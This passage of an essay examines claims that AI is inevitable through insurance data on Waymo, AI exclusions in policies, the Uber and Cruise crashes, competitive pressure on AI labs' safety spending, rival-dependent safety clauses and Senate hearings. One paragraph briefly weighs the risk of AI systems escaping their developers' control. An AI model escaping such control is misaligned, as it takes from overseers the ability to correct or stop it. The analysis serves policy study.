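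A larger study in 2024 covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, 88 and 92 percent fewer than the roughly 78 and 26 expected for human drivers. Compared only with drivers of newer cars, many of which had features such as automatic braking, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, which partly answers the objection that people compare self-driving cars with doing nothing.

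The injury result is based on two claims. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72 to 99 percent. Injury claims can also take years to arrive and settle. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticizes the first study for estimating how far the human drivers had driven. Waymo's advantage would be larger than reported if they drove less than Swiss Re assumed, because their true claim rate would be higher, and smaller if they drove more.

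Both companies also had an interest in a good result. Luigi Di Lillo of Swiss Re said the research showed how support from insurers could "spur widespread adoption" of the technology. Even so, the difference is large, and this kind of evidence can justify a lower premium because it shows how the cars performed, which a forecast of their arrival cannot do.

An insurer still has to decide how far to trust a small amount of data. Actuaries use a method called credibility, which blends a group's own record with the average for similar groups. The more data the group has, the more weight its own record gets. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied the method to 648 Waymo crashes that the company reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026:

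| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight on city's own rate | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 39% | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 46% | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 32% | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 12% | 6.1 |

Even after more than 46 million miles in Phoenix, for example, the city's own rate of 2.9 gets 46 percent of the weight in the blended rate, and the overall rate of 5.6 gets the other 54 percent. The crashes counted in these rates are far more common than the claims in the Swiss Re study, partly because companies must report many crashes that lead to no claim against them.

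Predicting the crash rate in a new city is much harder. Jang compared roads, traffic and population to judge which existing cities a new one most resembled. For Miami, the model's 95 percent range ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a roughly 250-fold difference. The middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver were 0.7 to 1.2, which is suspiciously low because no existing city had a rate below 2.9. These estimates appear to leave out the effect of the software that most of Waymo's cars used, which raised the estimated rate about sixfold. An insurer that used them without correction could charge far too little.

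Software updates create another problem for insurers, because an update can change overnight how every car in a fleet drives. An insurer that has learned how often the old version crashes may have to start again with the new one. A faulty update can also cause many crashes at once.

### AI exclusions

Insurers have reacted much faster to AI, mostly by refusing to cover it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from business policies. Berkley's exclusion would apply to any claim resulting from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG told regulators in Illinois that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase. It said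 it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers made similar requests. State regulators approved more than 80 percent of these requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so insurers don't have to write their own. The broadest applies to a business's general liability policy and excludes injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation. Another excludes only defamation and similar claims, and the third is for policies that cover a company's products. By July, more insurers were asking states for permission to use them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes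 Omnipresent* (2026).

In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and found no replacement coverage among products sold under ordinary state rules. In September, Rosanes reported that the ISO exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies (*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, 2026). That is probably still a small share, since millions of American businesses buy this insurance. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were also spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes.

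Many customers may not have noticed that insurers are excluding AI from their policies. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI, said that insurers were removing cover faster than they were adding it. She has an interest in saying so, but the filings support her claim. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes AI exclusions in directors' liability insurance as nearly absolute but not yet standard, so a company could still avoid them.

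Courts will have to decide which claims the AI exclusions apply to. Suppose an advertising agency uses a chatbot to draft a slogan, an employee rewrites it, and a competitor sues for defamation. The insurer could argue that the claim arose out of AI, while the agency could argue that it arose out of the employee's words. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects such coverage disputes.

Insurers say they worry that one AI fault could cause many losses at once. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that expensive public failures made this their top concern. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate how often losses will occur or how large they will be.

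No published document appears to show that an insurer changed its prices or coverage because someone called a technology inevitable. AIG's filing comes closest, since AIG expected insurance claims to increase, and an insurer that thought businesses would soon abandon AI would have little need for an exclusion. But AIG was forecasting insurance claims, and expecting AI to spread doesn't determine how an insurer should respond. According to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, some British insurers have begun to state explicitly that their policies cover AI, while American insurers still concentrate on exclusions.

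### Specialist AI cover

Some insurers sell separate AI policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes products from Munich Re and from Armilla, a startup that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests a customer's AI system before covering it, and the policy can pay if the system later performs much worse, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 percent to 85 percent and the drop causes losses. The test gives the insurer a starting point for setting a price even if the system has no history of claims.

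The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the United States, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and independent audits. A company that wants this cover must therefore let outsiders test its system. An audit can find weaknesses in one system, but it doesn't solve the problem of shared faults, because a thousand customers may have passed the same test using the same underlying model.

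### Whether insurance makes companies safer

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes control risk better than governments do. An insurer sees claims from many customers and loses money when it misjudges their risk. It can charge careless customers more, inspect their premises or refuse to cover them until they take precautions. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, makes a similar case for AI and urges insurers to promote good practice rather than exclude AI risks from coverage.

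American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. In 2015 its chief researcher said that cars with systems to prevent front-end crashes had 7 to 15 percent fewer property damage claims than comparable cars without them. Insurers could use that finding to offer discounts, and carmakers could use it to decide what to install.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to make their customers safer. An insurer that pays for a safety inspection may lose the customer to a competitor, which then benefits from the lower risk for free. It may also be easier to raise the premium or exclude the risk than to find out how to reduce it.

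Insurance against hacking gives both sides some evidence. Insurers sold it for years without demanding much security, then lost heavily when ransomware attacks increased around 2020. They raised prices and began requiring precautions, such as a second check when employees log in. This made customers take more care, but only after insurers had learned from large losses what to require. That may be too late for a risk that could cause a disaster before it produces many ordinary claims.

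An exclusion can also encourage care, because a company without insurance has to pay for the harm it causes. This works only if the company knows it has lost its cover and has enough money to pay. A startup with $10 million that causes $100 million of harm can lose only the $10 million, so it has too little reason to prevent the other $90 million of harm.

Insurers' losses are limited as well, because policies have a maximum payout. Suppose a precaution would remove a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. The precaution would be worth $10 million a year to society, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $25 million would save only $25,000 a year.

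Governments can raise that maximum by requiring more insurance. American nuclear operators, for example, must buy about $500 million of cover for each site and contribute to a much larger shared fund if an accident costs more. Their insurers inspect the plants, but federal regulators still set the safety rules.

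## How companies' safety spending responds to the fear of being overtaken

Insurance gives a company little reason to be careful if the company thinks a rival is about to put it out of business. Uber and Cruise were both trying to catch up with Waymo when their cars were involved in serious crashes, and investigators later described in detail which precautions the two companies had not taken. AI companies disclose much less about their precautions, but some have put in writing what they may do if a competitor takes fewer precautions.

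### Uber and the crash in Tempe

In an August 2016 interview, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said of self-driving cars that "this thing is going to happen", though he didn't know when (Carson, *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*). He also thought Uber was behind and had to be at least tied for first. He said that if a competitor got there first with much cheaper rides, "Uber is no longer a thing".

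On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

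| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | It keeps changing the classification, each time discarding the record of where she has been |
| 1.2 | It recognizes that a crash is imminent, but holds off braking for one second in case of a false alarm |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. Braking can no longer prevent the crash, so by design the system does not brake hard |
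| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

The software could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this. An experimental system will make such mistakes, so the NTSB focused on the safeguards that should have protected people from them.

Uber had removed two of those protections. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during tests because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. When Thatcham Research recreated the crash with a standard Volvo, the car either missed the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it. Uber had also gone from two operators in each car to one in the fall of 2017. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, including Cruise, used two.

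The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on a phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. A second operator in the car would have made it harder for the first to watch television. If two operators each looked away a third of the time, at unrelated moments, both would be looking away only a ninth of the time.

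Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, with no background in the field. The cars had cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, though they found violations when they did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and fired nine of them. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor.

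The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Arizona had not asked Uber for a safety plan. By late 2019 only 16 companies had sent the federal government a voluntary safety report, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that Arizona and the federal government require safety plans and evaluate them.

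After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it restricted its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. It again put two people in each car, added an alarm that sounded if the driver looked away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager. It also changed the frequency of its radars so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In a simulation of the crash, Uber's revised software braked more than four seconds before impact. None of these precautions needed a scientific breakthrough, but they made testing much slower.

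### Why Uber cut back

The NTSB did not establish that fear of a competitor caused any of these decisions. Uber gave a technical reason for disabling the Volvo's brakes. It said it had switched to single operators because a new tablet made the second operator's job simpler, and because the change let it run more test cars. The same number of operators could now run twice as many cars. Uber's wish to run more cars is the best evidence in the NTSB's report that it gave up a precaution for speed, but a company with no rivals might also want more test data for the same money.

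Kalanick resigned in June 2017, a few months before Uber switched to single operators, so the 2016 interview is weak evidence of why the company switched. Reporting from the time describes pressure from inside Uber. Wakabayashi (2018), in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, reported that Uber's cars struggled to average 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo reported nearly 5,600 in California. The companies may have counted interventions differently, but the gap was very large. The Arizona team was preparing for a visit from Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, who had considered closing the unit, so the engineers may have worried at least as much about him as about Waymo.

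Kalanick's prediction that coming second in self-driving cars would be fatal to Uber has also been wrong so far. Uber sold its self-driving unit to a startup, Aurora, in December 2020, and made its first annual operating profit in 2023. It now sells rides in other companies' self-driving cars, including Waymo's. Robotaxis may still hurt its business eventually.

### Cruise's growth targets

In 2021 General Motors expected Cruise to bring in $50 billion of revenue by 2030, according to The Market Online (2021). Two years later Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, described its growth to GM's investors as "exponential". He said Cruise had 390 driverless cars running at once and would have several times as many within six months, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *General Motors Q2 2023 Earnings Results & Report* (2023). He also said that Cruise would begin charging for rides in two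 or three more cities within 12 weeks, and that rides had grown by an average of 49 percent a month for six months, an elevenfold increase.

Vogt also said the cars were getting safer, with 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million miles. A million miles is far too little driving to show how often the cars will seriously injure someone.

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise to charge the public for driverless rides in San Francisco. A week later one of its cars drove through a green light into the path of a fire truck with its siren and lights on. The state then limited how many cars Cruise could run. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reports that Cruise continued its expansion strategy within that limit and still planned to enter Los Angeles and other cities.

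### The San Francisco crash

On October 2, 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 miles an hour and stopped with her underneath. Almost immediately, it began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour until its wheels slipped and it stopped on top of her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

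The car pulled over because its software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after a side impact without waiting for an answer from its remote staff. The car sent them a request for help but set off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. One of its side cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not recognize them.

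Koopman disputes Cruise's statement that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman. The car had accelerated from 5.5 to about 13.5 miles an hour while she was crossing in front of it, although California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. A slower car would have had more time to stop. Koopman accepts that some delay in braking was reasonable, but there is a stronger case against the car moving again after it hit her. A rule that the car must stay still after hitting a person until someone had checked the scene would have prevented the dragging, though the car would have blocked a lane.

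Cruise may have been reluctant to block lanes. City officials and residents had complained for months about stalled robotaxis, and Koopman suggests that this criticism could explain the decision to pull over at once. This is a guess, since the published investigation doesn't give that reason. If it is right, Cruise was responding to public pressure over traffic rather than to competition from Waymo.

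### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise's representatives met state and federal regulators that day and played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

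The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced on October 24 that Cruise could no longer run driverless cars in the state. Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide, recalled its software and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Vogt left, as did nine people the company linked to its poor response. Cruise created the post of chief safety officer only after these events.

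Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead officials. The lawyers did not interview the regulators, according to the full report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state commission. Later that year, the company agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over its report to NHTSA, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

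Fortune (2024) called the crash the most serious in Cruise's history. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM (2024) said expansion would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. The crash was one cause of the decision. Cruise's attempt to grow faster than Waymo left it further behind, because the crash kept its driverless cars off the road for more than a year while Waymo expanded.

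### Whether fear of Waymo explains the crash

Quinn Emanuel's report, the most detailed public account of Cruise's conduct, did not assess the safety of Cruise's cars or how the company managed safety, so it cannot show whether growth targets led Cruise to skip precautions. The main evidence that they did comes from insiders who spoke to journalists. The New York Times' *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023), as quoted in a *Slashdot Summary*, said that insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety. They said Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. Insiders who had just watched their company fail may have exaggerated Vogt's part in it, but his promises to investors at least confirm the emphasis on speed.

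Waymo faced the same competition in the same city. *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025) describes it as moving cautiously while Cruise charged ahead. Fear of being overtaken therefore does not force every company to cut precautions. Waymo had started years earlier and had a very rich parent, so it could be patient. That fits the race models, which predict that a team with a comfortable lead will take more care than one trying to catch up. But these are only three companies, and Uber and Cruise attract attention because their cars hurt people. A company that hurried but was lucky enough not to hurt anyone would not have been investigated.

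### Experiments and larger samples

Evidence from experiments and sports also suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that participants in a laboratory race became more likely to choose unsafe development when they fell behind. Experiments like this one can show that position in a race changes behavior, because researchers control what each player sees. However, the players' choices can't kill a pedestrian or lead to criminal charges, and the players have no safety department to object.

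Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied professional weightlifters, who must announce before each lift how much weight they will attempt. The announcement shows how much risk they intend to take, separately from how well they perform. Lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those far behind took less. If companies behave the same way, the most dangerous competitor would be the one just behind the leader. But unlike a weightlifter, who mainly loses points by attempting too much, a company can put other people in danger.

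A study of vehicle inspections is closer to that situation. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. This is a correlation, but it comes from a large sample of real businesses. Ordinary competition for customers appears to have weakened a legally required check, even though nobody was predicting a technological revolution.

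People who role-play the development of AI also tend to race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which participants play governments and AI companies. The organizers saw races destabilize the simulated world and found that good outcomes depended on cooperation. The sessions had no comparison group, and the designers had built the possibility of a race into the game, so the sessions are better for suggesting ideas than for testing them.

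### AI companies in a hurry

Leaked documents give some direct evidence of how AI companies react to a rival. Within two months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, Google was planning to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI and to speed up its reviews, according to documents that *The New York Times* had seen. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, thought the first company to introduce a product would be the long-term winner. In an email that the newspaper later quoted, he wrote that it would be a fatal error at that moment to "worry about things that can be fixed later".

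The fear in these documents had a real basis, since ChatGPT was extremely popular. But Microsoft's experience in search gave little support to the belief that the first company to launch wins. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, before Google had one open to the public. Bing's share of the worldwide search market rose by less than one percentage point that year.

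OpenAI has also shortened its tests. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Both accounts could be true. Automation can reduce weeks of a team's work to an afternoon, but testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after months of working with it.

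### What happened to OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI made the most specific promise about safety spending that any leading AI company had made. It created a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, over the next four years. Computing power often limits AI research, so such a promise could matter more than one about salaries.

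The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing OpenAI had secured "to date." If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, the team would get 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year, the team's share would fall from 5 percent in the first year to 0.6 percent in the fourth.

The team does not seem to have received even that. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Jeremy Kahn then reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and had never come close to giving it 20 percent. These people knew the team's side best, but OpenAI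 has not published figures that contradict them.

That August the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This covers much more than the original pledge, though it sounds similar. The original was for research that might earn nothing for years, the kind a company in a race is most tempted to postpone. Under the later wording, a company could also count filters that stop a chatbot from insulting customers, which it would need for commercial reasons anyway.

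### Counting AI safety

No leading AI company regularly publishes what it spends on safety. American accounting rules require a listed company to report its total research and development costs but not the part that goes to safety. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported spending $49 billion on research and development in 2024 but did not say how much went to safety. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing that year, but Epoch could not tell how much of that was for safety work.

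Others have tried to measure safety efforts in different ways. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated how many of the company's specialists in the dangers of advanced AI had left. The Emerging Technology Observatory, at Georgetown University, counted research articles on AI safety, and Stephen McAleese, an independent researcher, counted the people working across the field. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, grades companies in its AI Safety Index.

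| Source | Figure | What it counts as safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% of computing secured to date, over four years | Research on controlling AI smarter than people |
| Altman, 2024 | At least 20% of computing | Safety efforts anywhere in the company |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | About 16 people left of 30 | OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of advanced AI |
| Emerging Technology Observatory, 2024 | About 2% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 | Published research on AI safety, broadly defined |
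| McAleese, 2025 | About 600 technical and 500 other staff worldwide | Full-time work at organizations and teams focused on AI safety |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, D or D− for five others | Policies, tests, research and disclosure, as judged by a panel of experts |

These figures can't be combined into a budget, but they show that safety is a small part of the work, unless one uses Altman's definition. The index doesn't measure spending, and a company can raise its grade by publishing more about what it already does. Its most striking result was that no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people, although several expected to build such AI within years.

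Even an accurate safety budget could be a poor measure of safety. In early 2025 Anthropic tested a filter that blocked requests for help with dangerous weapons and added 23.7 percent to the computing cost of each answer. A year later the company described a version that added about 1 percent and refused fewer harmless requests. Judged by spending alone, this change would have looked like a steep cut in safety. Companies in a race are also most likely to keep precautions that cost almost nothing, so research that makes precautions cheaper may do more good than a promise to spend a fixed share on safety.

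### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that say which dangerous abilities they test for and which precautions they will take if they find them. Versions from all three of the best-graded companies let a company do less if others do less:

| Framework | When the clause applies | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards against that risk | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully and stay more protective than the rival |
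| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other companies do not adopt similar protocols | Decline to adopt some of its own | The clause sets none |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards | It must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy, which had committed it to pause if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it drops the promise to pause regardless of what other companies do. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that commitments by one company alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company said it would consider a delay if it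 was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk.

These clauses put the rival argument in writing. Stating the exception openly is more honest than making a promise and quietly breaking it, and OpenAI's conditions would make it hard to use the clause in secret. But the company decides whether the conditions have been met. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also a low standard. If the rival's safeguards stop 20 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 90 percent, OpenAI could in principle weaken its own until they stopped 21 percent, with only its own judgment about overall risk to prevent it.

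The strength of the argument depends on the danger. If a rival has released a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, a second company's strict safeguards protect few people, because an attacker can use the rival's model. The argument fails for AI systems that might escape their developers' control, because each one adds to the risk. If two companies each have a 10 percent chance of losing control of their system, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent, almost double the risk from one company alone. The clauses in the table do not clearly distinguish between these cases.

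The clauses also make one company's precautions depend on what it believes about another. Google DeepMind's version requires only that other companies lack similar protocols, so it could apply even if no competitor had built anything dangerous. As in the race models, companies that expect one another to be careless may all become less careful.

### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started a company that would build the most advanced AI. They argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to them, and that those models are too expensive for a university or a charity to train. They also argued that a company with a leading product can influence its competitors and the government. If powerful AI is coming anyway, they reasoned, it is better for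 people who worry about it to be among those building it.

Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published the first framework of the kind described above in September 2023, followed by OpenAI three months later and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic may have prompted the others, although the British government had also been asking companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Anthropic's researchers have published much work that others use, including methods for examining what happens inside a model. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, though it had not shown that the model could.

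But a careful company is still one more competitor. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a third team to two hostile ones raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent if the third behaves like the others. A careful company is supposed to behave differently, but its rivals may speed up because it exists. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working chatbot, Claude, and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* (2023) that rumors of an Anthropic chatbot spread inside OpenAI that fall, and OpenAI's leaders decided to release ChatGPT quickly. OpenAI had other reasons too, and would surely have released a chatbot at some point. But holding Claude back did not prevent the race, which may have started sooner because Anthropic was a competitor.

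Anthropic also has to keep up with its competitors to have any influence. Investors must believe it can win, and its researchers need the newest models, so each precaution that takes much time or money threatens the position that was meant to justify building AI. Anthropic's employees can sincerely want to be careful and still find, at every decision, that falling behind looks worse. Outsiders can test the defence by looking for precautions that made the company give up a launch, a large customer or its place in the race. Stricter safeguards on a model that goes on sale anyway are weaker evidence. Keeping its promise to pause would have been much stronger evidence, but Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to pause.

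## How lawmakers handle the claim that AI cannot be stopped

Companies that say they cannot risk slowing down alone often add that a government could slow all of them down together. Lawmakers have little reason to try if they think nobody can slow AI. Their hearings, strategies and votes partly show how much that belief affects them.

### Six hearings in the US Senate

In 2023 and 2024, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI oversight. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed the 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach grouped the witnesses by the interests they represented, then coded passages of about three lines each to find recurring beliefs about AI. The three that recurred were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies that build it are serving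 the country's values and interests.

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", since algorithms were widely published and people could send software across the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey used the same image and said that AI was exploding globally. Blumenthal said of experts' calls for a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and very few people to enforce the law.

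Dally was right about published methods, but the most advanced models also require very large numbers of chips, many of which Nvidia designs. The US had restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022, so Nvidia had an interest in persuading senators that controls were pointless.

According to Leach, belief in inevitability had "a direct impact" on how senators saw their role, and led Blumenthal to conclude that Congress would not slow AI or meaningfully shape it. Blumenthal's later conduct contradicts much of this. In September 2023, less than two months after the gold rush remark, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a license from an independent body before developing the most powerful models. A regulator that can refuse a license can delay a product or keep it off the market. Even the gold rush remark was a complaint that there were no rules.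 Blumenthal had given up on a general pause but still wanted binding regulation, as one would expect of someone who thinks a technology's arrival is inevitable but the form it takes is not.

The order of events also makes it hard to show that senators got the idea from industry witnesses. Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally did not testify until the third, in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI did testify at the first, but Leach acknowledges that Altman never explicitly called AI inevitable. Leach reasonably infers that Altman took AI's arrival for granted, because he contrasted giving people time to adjust to AI with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. But Altman also asked Congress to create an agency to license the most capable models, so he was not telling senators that regulation was hopeless.

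Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but gives inconsistent figures. The paper first reports that 21 people testified, but later that ten of sixteen participants represented industry. Its witness list has 21 names, including eight current technology company executives. Adding the professors Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach lists under both academia and industry, brings the total to ten, which is less than half of 21. Bengio had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, so he hardly spoke for the companies. The total reaches 13 only if one also counts an AI ethics researcher and two former insiders who had come to criticize the industry. Still, the eight executives were the largest group, and the list includes nobody from a labor union.

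Leach also does not report how often anyone called AI inevitable, so a few striking quotations could make the belief look more common than it was. When researchers counted such claims in the House of Lords inquiry on driverless vehicles, they found them in only 3 percent of the paragraphs.

The hearings are better evidence of how a cautious promise can become an accepted fact. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's current systems could not help with climate change or cancer, but that it hoped to build tools that one day would. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Sociologists of technology have described this pattern of secondhand certainty.

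Leach also points out that companies described AI as unstoppable but so fragile that strict rules might stifle it. Both claims can be true if the companies mean that somebody will build AI but Americans may not be first. Dally, for example, wanted the senators to weigh security against "preserving the U.S. lead". Whether this argument about a rival justifies lighter rules depends on what China is doing, which senators can investigate.

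### National strategies and manifestos

Governments had been calling AI inevitable for years before these hearings. *Talking AI into Being* (2022), by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. According to the summary in Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They also used the uncertainty of AI's future as a reason for governments to lead. Bareis and Katzenbach thought such promises could make it hard for a country to change course, because investors want returns and citizens expect governments to deliver.

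The four countries then regulated AI very differently. From 2023, China required companies to register many public chatbots and assess their security. France and Germany came under the European Union's AI Act in 2024. Both had AI companies of their own, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and both had tried to replace the Act's binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The United States passed no comparable law. As with self-driving cars, calling the technology inevitable did not determine how strictly a government regulated it.

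Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that AI could wipe out humanity, the investor Marc Andreessen wants to build it as fast as possible, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on present harms to marginalized people. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps treat AI's path as fixed, and that this narrows the policies governments consider.

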